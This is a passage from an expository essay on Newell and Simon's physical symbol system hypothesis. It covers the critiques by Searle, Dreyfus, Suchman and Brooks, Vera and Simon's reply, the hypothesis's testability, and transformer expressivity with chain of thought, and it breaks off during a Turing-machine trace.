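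Searle also objected that adding a camera and limbs concedes his main point, because meaning then depends on more than a program. The cup example supports him, since the kitchen robot and the disconnected computer run the same programs, yet only the robot refers to a cup. If understanding a sentence about a particular cup requires referring to it, no program is enough by itself. But Newell's hypothesis is about *physical* symbol systems, which are machines, not programs, and a machine can include a camera and an arm. Searle's argument defeats the claim that a program alone is sufficient, but not the claim that a suitably equipped symbol system is.

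### Reference, understanding and consciousness

Much of this argument conflates three questions: whether a system's symbols refer to anything, whether the system understands them, and whether it is conscious.

Newell's theory is most useful for explaining reference, and it allows designation to be indirect. If the engineer had looked at a real cup before typing in the record, the computer's behaviour would have depended on that cup through the engineer. People rely on similar chains when they talk about Napoleon. Indirect designation also matters for language models, which learn largely from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. By Newell and Simon's definition, however, text written by people who have seen horses could connect a model to horses indirectly. Whether this connection is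 enough for meaning is still disputed.

Researchers who disagree about whether anyone has solved the grounding problem often have different questions in mind. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) discusses a paper in which Luc Steels declared the problem solved, and calls the problem ill-posed because it starts from Newell and Simon's idea of a symbol system. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) concludes that no proposed solution explains how a symbol can be about something without a person to interpret it. A robot that reliably connects words with objects could satisfy Harnad's requirement of physical reference and still leave this wider question unanswered.

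Tests can also confuse understanding how to use a word with knowing what it refers to. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models with questions built around an unknown word, "kluben". A good answer is evidence of one kind of understanding, since it shows that a model can work out from context how to use a new word. But it doesn't test reference, because an invented word has no object for the model to pick out.

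The hypothesis covers understanding if understanding a story means being able to answer questions about it, draw conclusions from it and act on them, since these abilities are part of general intelligent action. Searle meant something more, a state that is in itself about restaurants and hamburgers, regardless of how an observer interprets it. He admitted that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute such states to a robot that behaved just like a person, until one learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But no one would deny that a person understands just because neurons completely explained the person's behaviour. His position therefore depends on the claim that neurons have a power that symbol manipulation lacks, which the 1975 hypothesis neither includes nor contradicts.

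The hypothesis does not address consciousness. Newell and colleagues included self-awareness among the requirements on a mind but admitted they could not tell what function it serves. Searle's 1980 paper is mainly about understanding, and he made consciousness central only in later versions of the argument. Harnad proposed two tests for grounded symbols: whether the system meets his formal definition, and whether it can distinguish, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He accepted that passing both would not guarantee that a system had subjective meaning, and he did not think any test could do better.

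## The view that intelligent action does not rest on stored symbols

Searle and Harnad asked what symbols mean to a machine that manipulates them. Other critics doubted that people need stored symbols for most of what they do. Someone who catches a ball or walks through a crowd doesn't seem to consult a description of the scene or a list of steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each used observations like this to argue against symbolic theories of the mind. Suchman's term "situated action", meaning action that depends on its circumstances, became the name of a loose movement, which Simon answered in 1993.

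### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that Newell and Simon were wrongly inferring that people follow rules from the fact that rules can often describe their orderly behaviour. People can behave in a way that fits rules without following them, just as planets move according to equations without solving them.

Dreyfus thought the main difficulty for rules was determining what is relevant. A program that predicts horse races can weigh each horse's age and past results. But a race may also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A person who hears about the quarrel can see that it matters, although nobody listed quarrels in advance. A programmer could add a rule about quarrels, but the rule would have exceptions, and the program would need more rules to recognise those, and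 so on. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world, which make some things stand out before any reasoning begins.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart also argued that learners start with explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and stop using them as they become expert. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

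An informal test of one player is weak evidence, but it suggests that Kaplan wasn't consciously calculating his moves. He could still have been using stored symbols. Soar's productions match without deliberate reasoning, and Simon had attributed chess skill to a large memory for familiar patterns, which a master recognises at a glance. The argument from relevance is harder to answer, because a pattern that nobody has stored cannot match anything.

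### Suchman on plans

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, contrasted two views of purposeful action. In the view Suchman attributed to cognitive science, plans come before action and prescribe it at any level of detail. She studied people using a photocopier with a built-in help system, which worked out a plan from the job they had requested and treated each action it could detect as a step in that plan. The system had no access to their conversation, so it could treat an attempt to correct an error as the next step.

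Suchman argued that a model, strictly speaking, has the same structure as the thing it represents, the way the parts of a DNA model correspond to parts of the molecule. A plan consists of goals, preconditions and consequences arranged in a hierarchy, and she doubted that action has these parts. She thought plans might only model how people talk about action. She saw plans as resources that people use to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards.

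Her best-known example is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and plans a route. Once the canoe is in the current, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. But she accepted that the plan can put the canoe in a good position at the start, so it is, in the ordinary sense, one cause of how the trip goes. Her argument is stronger if it is only about the individual paddle strokes, which no plan made on the bank could specify.

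### A robot that keeps no map

Brooks tried to show by building robots that one can get sensible behaviour without a central description of the world. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes the design, which he called the subsumption architecture. Its first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Avoid | moves the robot away from obstacles and stops it if something is directly ahead |
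| Wander | picks a new random direction about every ten seconds |
| Explore | looks for a distant open place and steers towards it, overriding the direction from the wander layer |

The lowest layer treats every obstacle as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it is. Suppose the push is 1/d², where d is the distance in metres. A box one metre ahead pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1, and a wall two metres to the robot's left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/4. The combined force points backwards, angled about 14 degrees towards the robot's right. If the total force exceeds a threshold, the robot turns in that direction and moves off. It does not store these readings, and it takes new ones a second later.

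All three layers run at once, so the avoid layer keeps working while the explore layer steers. Allen could stand in the middle of a room until someone approached and then hurry away without hitting anything, or wander around a laboratory and head for its far end. It could not go back to a room it had visited, because it had no record of rooms. It also could not learn or follow a new instruction.

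Brooks planned eight levels of competence, and the robot Allen had the lowest three. The fourth was to build a map and plan routes with it, and the seventh was to make and carry out plans for changing the world. He therefore did not oppose all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical study of his work, reproduces his complaint that critics had misread him on this point. He rejected explicit goals and the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence, but allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

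The higher levels proved difficult. Herbert, a later robot that was supposed to collect drink cans from offices, was very unreliable. Engineers found that a small change to a lower layer could force them to redesign the whole controller, because upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones. The approach did well commercially on a simpler task, cleaning floors. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners, from a company Brooks co-founded, worked without a map, although the company added mapping to its better models in 2015.

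### Vera and Simon's reply

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that the systems this movement offered as counterexamples do use symbols, and that symbolic systems can already act quickly in a changing world. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, such as an object, a pattern of sensory stimuli or a movement.

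Vera and Simon began with driving. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel. They described this as a production, "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The eyes and brain turn a complicated image into a symbol for the curve, the production matches it, and a symbol for turning sets off the right muscle movements. The driver is unaware of most of this, but a process can be symbolic whether or not the person is aware of it.

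Such a rule seems to need endless qualifications, for example about forks in the road. Vera and Simon answered that other productions direct attention and so determine which road counts as "the road". Similarly, someone can notice that a cupboard is bare without listing the foods that aren't in it. This reduces Dreyfus's regress without ending it, because something must still direct attention to a fact as unusual as the jockey's quarrel.

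Vera and Simon thought Suchman's canoe example relied on too rigid an idea of a plan. Experienced canoeists choose a rough path, leave it to avoid a rock, and return to it when they can. Most human plans, they argued, are strategies like this, in which each step depends on what happens. They added that stunt performers attribute nearly all of their safety to planning. Such a plan guides action as it happens, but the paddle strokes still depend on skill rather than the plan, which was the more defensible part of Suchman's claim.

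### Bees, blocks and markers

Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi plays Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi makes no plans. It follows rules such as "when you are being chased, run away", and it identifies things by their current role, such as the-bee-that-is-chasing-me, which may be a different bee a moment later. Agre and Chapman concluded that Pengi doesn't use symbols in the traditional sense, because it has no variables tied to particular objects.

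Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning "that bee" and "she" would not be symbols either. "The-bee-that-is-chasing-me" designates whichever bee is doing the chasing. They also noted that a Soar model of an expert Super Mario player, which Newell had helped to build, uses the category "closest enemy" in the same way.

Chapman built a similar program that stacks lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". To check whether a block is free to move, the program puts one marker on it and runs another to the top of the stack. If both markers end up at the same block, nothing is on top of it. Vera and Simon observed that these markers are not physically on the blocks, so they must be representations inside the program. They were right about this and about the bee, because a system that represents things by their role is still representing them.

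They also doubted that Pengi was a good test. Everything in the game is visible on the screen, the player controls only one penguin, and the programmers had to write rules for every situation in advance. A chimpanzee shown hidden food along a roundabout route can later go straight to it, which requires a lasting representation of places it can't see.

### The Tower of Hanoi without a plan

Vera and Simon also reanalysed the Tower of Hanoi, a standard puzzle for planning programs, to show that symbols and reactive behaviour are compatible. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move all the discs to C, one at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

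A planning program divides the problem of moving three discs to C into three steps: move the upper two to B, move the largest to C, then move those two from B to C. It divides the problem of moving two discs in the same way and keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory. It can output every move without any information about where the discs are.

Vera and Simon compared this with a program that looks at the pegs before each move and keeps only one goal at a time:

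1. Find the largest disc that is not yet on C, and set the goal of moving it there.
2. If the goal is a legal move, make it and go back to step 1.
3. If it isn't, find the largest disc in the way, either above the disc to be moved or on the peg where it should go. Replace the goal with moving that disc to the third peg, and go back to step 2.

With the discs numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, this solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible:

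| Move | Goal from step 1 | Discs in the way | Move made | Pegs afterwards, from the bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to C | 2, then 1 | 1 to C | A: 3, 2; C: 1 |
| 2 | 3 to C | 2 | 2 to B | A: 3; B: 2; C: 1 |
| 3 | 3 to C | 1 | 1 to B | A: 3; B: 2, 1 |
| 4 | 3 to C | none | 3 to C | B: 2, 1; C: 3 |
| 5 | 2 to C | 1 | 1 to A | A: 1; B: 2; C: 3 |
| 6 | 2 to C | none | 2 to C | A: 1; C: 3, 2 |
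| 7 | 1 to C | none | 1 to C | C: 3, 2, 1 |

Suppose someone puts disc 1 back on top of disc 2 after the fifth move. The program that looks at the discs will detect that disc 1 is in the way and move it again. The planning program will still output the instruction to move disc 2 to C, which is now impossible.

The program that looks at the puzzle has no plan or model of it, so it fits the movement's own description of situated action, yet it consists of seven ordinary productions that test and write symbols. It clearly refutes the idea that a symbolic program must plan everything beforehand. The argument is weakest at the step "find the largest disc", because the program gets this information from ready-made tests, while a robot with a camera might have to do most of its work to obtain it. Vera and Simon agreed that such perception is complicated and that programs had managed it only with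 great difficulty.

They added that people new to the puzzle often use a version of this reactive method and plan more as they improve. Dreyfus described the opposite development. He could reply that a puzzle with exact rules rewards planning more than driving or conversation does.

### Fires and roads

Vera and Simon's evidence on speed came from two larger systems. One was Phoenix, which fought forest fires in a simulation of Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that moved them out of danger within seconds. A separate planning component worked over hours and revised its plans when a bulldozer had fled. Phoenix's designers thought that reflexes alone could never arrange for two bulldozers to meet on the far side of a fire.

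Navlab, a real vehicle, drove itself along a half-mile suburban route with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later exceeded 40 on a public highway. Vera and Simon mentioned that earlier indoor robots, which resembled Brooks's, had failed badly when the same researchers took them outside.

Navlab supports Vera and Simon's case less than it seems to. In one version, a neural network steered the vehicle after training on video of the road and the movements of a human driver. A planner with a map took over when the vehicle had to decide where to go, because the network could not decide to turn left to reach a goal. Navlab therefore showed that a vehicle could combine symbolic planning with fast reactions, but a neural network produced the reactions. Vera and Simon wrote in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic too, but declined to argue the point.

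### The replies in the same issue

The same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* included Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) and Greeno and Moore's *Situativity and Symbols* (1993). The psychologist James Greeno had studied how people solve problems with the things around them. In one of his examples, someone needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. They measured out half a cup, spread it into a circle and cut away a quarter, without working out that the answer was three-eighths of a cup. Vera and Simon thought this showed only that school arithmetic does not always transfer to the kitchen.

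William Clancey (1993) wrote the longest reply, also called *Situated Action*. He knew the symbolic approach from building expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules. He accepted that symbolic models can describe human behaviour and control useful robots, but objected that a description of behaviour need not be the mechanism that produces it.

Clancey distinguished symbols that a person reads and interprets, such as a recipe or a map, from patterns that only a scientist looking inside interprets. Vera and Simon had written that DNA represents information symbolically. A biologist can read a DNA sequence as a code, but the animal that carries it doesn't read it. Clancey thought the signals in Brooks's robots were like DNA in this respect. He explained that when situated-action researchers denied that there were symbols in the head, they meant that there was nothing there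 for the person to read.

If so, part of the dispute was about words, because Newell had never supposed that anyone reads the symbols in their own head. In his machines, the control interprets them mechanically. But Clancey also had an objection that doesn't depend on wording. MYCIN, a medical expert system, prompts the doctor to say whether a patient has a weakened immune system. The doctor has to judge what that means for this patient, and the program then applies fixed rules to the answer. Clancey held that people continually reinterpret their categories in this way, whereas programs stay within the ones they were given. The drawing program AARON, for example, could produce endless pictures of people and trees but could never draw a crocodile. This objection is close to Dreyfus's point about relevance, and the Tower of Hanoi program does not answer it, since its designers chose its categories.

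Clancey's own theory was more speculative. Following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, he proposed that the brain forms new patterns of coordination each time a person acts and never retrieves a stored one. He admitted that Brooks's robots were poor models of this, because their repertoire was fixed and they did not learn.

Vera and Simon answered Clancey in the same issue and continued to define symbols as patterns that denote. In their original article, they had already conceded that real situations are too complicated for any internal model to capture, so a model has to be simple and the system must keep checking it against the world. They had also conceded that early artificial intelligence paid little attention to the difference between a representation in memory and the thing itself, and that a language of neurons might describe events lasting a few milliseconds better than a language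 of symbols. They still held that situated action is a kind of symbol processing and not a new approach to the mind.

The psychologist Donald Norman, quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, observed that supporters of new approaches dwell on the flaws of old ones, while defenders of the old discount "the powers or even the novelty of the new". *Situated Action* does the latter. *Situated cognition*, a later philosophical article, argues that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated movement's claims but overlooked a reading of the movement that may contain a revolutionary insight.

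### A wider sense of "symbol"

The exchange showed that a symbolic program can react to its surroundings without a detailed model or a fixed plan, and that neither side expected planning alone to be enough in a changing world. It left open whether Brooks's robots are symbol systems. Vera and Simon argued that they are, but they used a broader sense of "symbol" than Newell's.

Vera and Simon called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because each robot processes signals from its sensors and produces further signals that drive its motors. By Newell's 1989 definition, Allen is not a symbol system. Much like a basic pocket calculator, it stores a few numbers for a moment, but none of its signals gives access to a structure elsewhere in memory, and it cannot interpret a stored instruction. Allen hardly meets Vera and Simon's own definition either, which requires a memory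 that retains symbol structures, since they say the robots discard information after using it. Pengi comes closer, because a marker leads the program to a particular object on the screen, but it cannot take in a new instruction and carry it out.

Clancey complained that this use of the term puts vending machines, cats, Soar and people in one class, and David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who had trained Navlab's network, soon made a related criticism. Vera and Simon did not need so broad a class. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about *general* intelligent action, and a robot that avoids furniture doesn't have general intelligence. Vera and Simon could have agreed that Allen has no symbols and pointed out that it also can't find its way back to a room, as the hypothesis would lead one to expect. They make this argument when they doubt whether Brooks's approach would extend to harder problems.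 Relying on it would have left the hypothesis open to refutation by a robot that could do whatever people can once enough layers were added.

### Soar outside the laboratory puzzle

Soar's developers answered the charge of slowness more directly, by using Soar to control robots. By 1990 Laird and Rosenbloom had connected it to a small mobile robot and to a robot arm with a camera. New sensor readings enter working memory and can affect the next decision. Soar plans only when it reaches an impasse, and chunking then lets it react without planning the next time. Whether Soar plans or reacts therefore depends on how much it has learned, whereas Suchman treated the difference between planning and reacting as one between two views of action.

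A later Soar program, TacAir-Soar, flew the US fixed-wing aircraft in a two-day simulated military exercise in 1997, using more than 5,000 rules. It had to respond to other aircraft and change its mission when it received new orders. But programmers wrote those rules, so the program is better evidence about speed than about how an agent comes to recognize what is relevant. Rosie, a more recent robot agent built in Soar, can learn games and household tasks from instructions in English. This ability best supports Newell's case for interpretation, and neither Allen nor Pengi had it.

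Soar has also changed in a way that Brooks might have welcomed. It now has a separate spatial memory that holds the shapes and positions of objects as continuous quantities. Productions can query this memory to check whether one object is touching another, and only the result enters working memory as a symbol. Soar does not represent the rest of the scene in symbols until the task requires it.

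## Whether the hypothesis can be tested or is true by definition

Brooks's robots are symbol systems in Vera and Simon's wide sense but not in Newell's narrower one. If supporters of the hypothesis could switch between these senses, no robot could refute it. They could say that an intelligent robot had symbols in the wide sense, and that an unintelligent one lacked them in the narrow sense. To test the hypothesis, they have to keep to one sense.

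On the loose reading, a symbol is any pattern inside a system that stands for something and affects what the system does. Vera and Simon wrote that a neuron's activation can be a symbol as easily as a tiny magnetic field in a computer can. They held that even in a built-in reflex, the incoming nerve impulse denotes whatever produced it and the outgoing signal denotes the action.

The strict reading follows Newell's 1989 definition. A symbol must be a token that the system can copy from one structure to another. It must also give access to structures stored elsewhere and be able to form part of a program that the system executes.

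### One network, two verdicts

ALVINN was the neural network that steered Navlab. In one version, a camera image of 30 by 32 points sets the activation of 960 input units. These connect to five hidden units, which connect to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network therefore has 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights.

Suppose the road bends to the left and the hidden units take the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 (the numbers are invented). On the loose reading, this pattern is a symbol for the bend, because the bend causes it and it makes the wheel turn.

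On the strict reading, a pattern of activations in ALVINN is not a symbol. A Lisp program can copy the symbol LEFT-BEND into any list, and the symbol will still lead to the same stored information. In ALVINN, an activation's effect depends on which unit has it, so swapping the first two values in the pattern could change how the wheel turns. The pattern also does not lead to any stored structure. ALVINN has nowhere to keep an instruction such as "stop at the next left bend", so it could not carry one out later.

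Both sides could know every weight in ALVINN and still disagree about whether it is a symbol system. Such a dispute is about concepts, which is one of the possibilities the subtitle of *Situated cognition* raises about the whole debate.

ALVINN probably does not meet even Vera and Simon's stated definition, which requires a process that can compare two patterns and classify them as the same or different. ALVINN has no separate process for this, and its output changes as the image changes.

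### Touretzky and Pomerleau's objection

Researchers at Newell's own university had already asked how networks relate to the hypothesis, as Derthick and Plaut (1986) did in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?* Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, had suggested that connectionists might need to rebuild the symbolic level rather than reject it, so his later objection to Vera and Simon's account of the ALVINN network did not come from hostility to symbols. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, he and ALVINN's developer, Pomerleau, complained that Vera and Simon had forced the network into "their already bulging symbolist tent" and stretched the hypothesis too far (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1994).

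They argued that if signals count as symbols, both halves of the hypothesis become trivial. Necessity would be trivial because every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals. Sufficiency would be trivial because symbol systems are universal, so one could simulate whatever happens in a brain, given enough memory and time. Only a dualist, who believes the mind is not physical, or another kind of mystic could deny this.

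The argument about necessity is convincing, but the one about sufficiency skips steps. ALVINN is not universal, so anyone who counts it as a symbol system can't assume that all symbol systems are universal. One can also reject sufficiency without being a dualist. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, though few researchers agree with him.

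A larger difficulty is that the same argument works on the strict reading. A computer running Lisp is a symbol system by the strictest standard. It could simulate ALVINN by storing the 4,950 weights in lists and doing the arithmetic, and in principle it could simulate a brain neuron by neuron. The symbols in such a program would designate units and weights, not roads and bends. Nilsson accepted that a computer can simulate any physical process this way, but added that describing the simulation in terms of symbols could be unmanageably cumbersome.

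A stricter definition of "symbol" therefore gives the necessity claim content but adds little to the sufficiency claim. The sufficiency claim is informative about how to build a mind only if the symbols stand for the things the mind thinks about, as they did in the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon's evidence came from programs of this kind, though their wording of the hypothesis does not require symbols to stand for such things.

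Vera and Simon published a reply alongside the objection, but their original article already suggested one. The article ends with a more demanding version of the hypothesis, in which intelligent systems can handle patterns of any variety and complexity, build them into structures, and store and modify those structures in memory. This version is not trivial, but it excludes ALVINN, which stores nothing as it drives. It is therefore inconsistent with Vera and Simon's footnote that the network is symbolic.

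They also wrote that nobody had described an intelligent system without at least rudimentary representations. This claim is less empirical than it looks, because they required so little of a representation. A single production was enough, with one symbol for the situation and another for the response, so anything that reacts to its surroundings for a purpose would qualify. Agre complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right" (quoted in LibreTexts).

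In his response to Vera and Simon, Clancey accepted that "symbol" can usefully cover words, smoke signals, neural maps and icons, but he thought a science of symbols had to distinguish how each kind is built, develops and interacts with other things. Using the word this broadly is harmful only when evidence about one kind of symbol is used to support a claim about another. For example, ALVINN's success on the road is not evidence that drivers use productions.

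### Rocks, walls and traffic lights

Vera and Simon sometimes made a weaker claim, that one can *represent* mental processes as the work of a symbol system. They thought decades of successful programs had put this beyond question. But programs can represent the weather too, and that does not make a storm a symbol system. Some philosophers went further and argued that one can describe any object as running any program. If so, calling the brain a symbol system would tell us nothing about it.

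Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of this argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He had once proposed that mental states are computational states, but by then he wanted to refute the idea. He claimed that every ordinary object goes through the states of every finite automaton that has no inputs.

A traffic light that changes from red to green to amber and back to red can illustrate his method. Suppose that someone watches a rock for six minutes. Heat, radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states r1 to r6:

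| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| State of the traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber |

If "red" means that the rock is in r1 or r4, "green" that it is in r2 or r5, and "amber" that it is in r3 or r6, then the rock goes through the light's cycle twice, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. Other definitions would give it the states of any other automaton.

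Searle reached a similar conclusion in his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, because an observer has to assign it that role. This contradicts Newell, who held that a system level such as the symbol level is a property of nature.

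David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did during those six minutes, but a system that implements a program must also be disposed to respond correctly in situations that never occur. If a real traffic light had started on green, it would have changed to amber. If someone had warmed the rock beforehand, it might never have entered any of the states r1 to r6, and the definitions assign colours only to those states. Searle's wall fails for the same reason. If a typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, but we have no reason to expect that the wall would have changed to match.

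Chalmers then found that this condition was not enough. Suppose the rock contains one part that works as a reliable clock and another that works as a dial, which stays in whichever of three positions it starts in. The first position means that the cycle starts on red, the second on green, and the third on amber. "Green" can then mean the first position at minute 2, the second at minute 1, the third at minute 3, and so on. The colours now follow in the right order from any starting point, including those that never occur, but the rock still does not seem to be a traffic-light controller.

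In most interesting computations, each state is made up of many smaller ones. Chalmers also required each smaller state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these parts to affect one another as the program specifies. The shop machine with twenty stored prices has such parts, since each price can change separately. Putnam's method does not identify any such parts in a rock, because it only lists states of the whole rock.

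A system is very unlikely to meet this condition by accident. Twenty parts that can each be on or off have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and each combination has to lead to the correct next one. If each next combination were chosen at random, the chance that all would be correct would be about one in 10^6,300,000.

Chalmers accepted that every object implements *some* computation. A rock, for example, implements an automaton with one state that never changes. This does not threaten computational theories, because the argument against them works only if every object implements every computation. A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a separate part, since a sufficiently contrived way of dividing up an object might bring back some of the unwanted cases. Chalmers's answer works best if one has to identify the parts physically, for instance by their location, before matching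 them to a program.

Newell's definitions already include versions of both conditions, because designation depends partly on what would happen if the designated thing were different, and memory structures must be able to change independently. Searle's wall is therefore not a symbol system on the strict reading, and whether a brain is one remains an empirical question.

Chalmers's answer helps the loose reading much less. ALVINN's signals control the steering and would have turned the wheel differently on a different road, so they are not like the colours of Putnam's rock. But the loose reading still covers ALVINN and every animal with a nervous system. It can describe real causes and still be too broad to explain how intelligence works.

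### Results that would count against the hypothesis

*Lecture 2 Quotes* quotes Newell and Simon calling their explanation of symbols "a scientific proposition about Nature". They also describe every new program as an experiment. These descriptions are accurate only if some possible result would count against the hypothesis.

| Claim | Loose reading rules out | Strict reading rules out |
|---|---|---|
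| Necessity | general intelligence without internal signals that affect behaviour | general intelligence without separately changeable structures, tokens that give access to them, or stored instructions |
| Sufficiency | general intelligence that no computer could reproduce | the same |

On the loose reading, only something close to magic could refute the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. Researchers can look for evidence about the strict reading, however. Suppose someone tells an intelligent system to press the left key for red and the right key for green. If the system stores this instruction as a symbol structure, some part of its state should record "left" as the response to red. Replacing that part with the one for "right" should change the response to red without changing the response to green or anything else the system knows. The token for "left" should also work in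 other instructions, such as "raise your left hand".

Researchers would have strong evidence against necessity if they searched a generally intelligent system thoroughly and found either that every change large enough to alter one response also disturbed many unrelated ones, or that whatever represents "left" in one instruction is useless in all others. Artificial networks are much easier to test than people, because researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, but nobody can edit a human memory this precisely.

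Defenders would have two ways to explain away a bad result. The 1989 definition leaves the grain size of memory structures open, so they could keep suggesting a different size unless researchers chose one before looking. They could also deny that a system has general intelligence if it cannot follow new instructions. This is reasonable, given that Newell and Simon meant intelligence with the scope of human action, but it makes some ability to follow instructions necessary by definition. Researchers could then test only whether a system that follows new instructions stores them in separable structures made of reusable tokens.

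Sufficiency is harder to test on either reading. A proof that some human ability is not computable would refute it, as Penrose's argument would if it were right. Newell and Simon also allowed for limits on speed and complexity, so the claim would be weakened if every symbolic program for some ordinary human task needed more operations than any physical machine could perform in time.

Failures of symbolic programs can still count against the narrower claim that symbols for roads, words and goals are enough. Researchers would have good reason to abandon it if programs built from such symbols kept failing at perception and ordinary language while trained networks succeeded. Rosenbloom acknowledged that much of this has already happened.

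### The comparison with cells

Newell and Simon's favourite comparison, the cell doctrine, faced a test in the late nineteenth century. Camillo Golgi believed that the nervous system was a continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal believed it consisted of separate cells. If Golgi had been right, nervous tissue would have been a major exception to the doctrine. Cajal's drawings of stained tissue supported his view, and in the 1950s electron microscopes showed the gaps between the cells.

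Biologists could settle the question because a cell has a boundary they can look for. If they had called any region of living tissue a cell, Golgi's net would also have consisted of cells, and no observation under a microscope could have counted against the doctrine. The loose reading applies the word "symbol" just as broadly, so the comparison fails for that reading.

The comparison works better on the strict reading, which describes a kind of structure that researchers could look for and fail to find. But biologists had seen cells in many plants and animals before they generalised to all living things, whereas by 1975 symbols of Newell and Simon's kind had been directly observed only in computers, which engineers had designed to contain them. Newell and Simon had to infer the symbols in people from their behaviour.

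## Whether reasoning neural networks are symbol systems

Researchers can now test the necessity claim on neural networks that reason. Language models write software, follow unfamiliar instructions and do original mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that by 2025 these models had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with advanced problems.

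Current language models are transformers, which Keller and Eisenmann describe step by step. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so "bat" may lose its associations with animals if "baseball" came before it. A small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and further training rewards useful answers. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate steps, known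 as a chain of thought, before they answer.

Keller and Eisenmann contrast the transformer with Soar, which stores and manipulates symbols explicitly. Nothing in a transformer's architecture or training explicitly rewards it for having symbols. On the strict reading, a symbol system needs structures it can change separately, tokens that give access to them, and stored instructions it can carry out. A transformer could acquire these inside the network during training, or have them in the text it reads and writes.

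### Answering at once and writing out steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person can find the final order by updating it after each swap, so the number of updates grows with the list. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is. If it has to answer in a single pass through those layers, it may not have enough of them to track every swap.

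Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the circuits can grow wider as the input gets longer. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not include the problem of the five cups. If they are right, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal then work out how much more a transformer can solve by writing tokens and reading them back. In the table, n is the length of the input.

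| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most what a Turing machine can compute with a logarithmic amount of working memory |
| about n | everything a finite automaton can, including the order of the cups |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

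To prove that transformers can do as much as the last two rows state, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed a somewhat idealised network. The precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, its attention divides its weight evenly among the best matches and ignores everything else, and its layers rescale their inputs in a slightly unusual way. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers of bounded depth and precision, and uses rearranging five objects as one of its examples.

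Without a limit on the number of steps, a transformer can be universal. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved this by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine one step at a time. It never stores the tape as such and keeps only a record of what the machine has done. Part of such a record might look like this:

```
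Step    Square    Symbol written    Move
1       5         1                 right
2       6         0                 left
3       5         0                 right
4       6         ?
```

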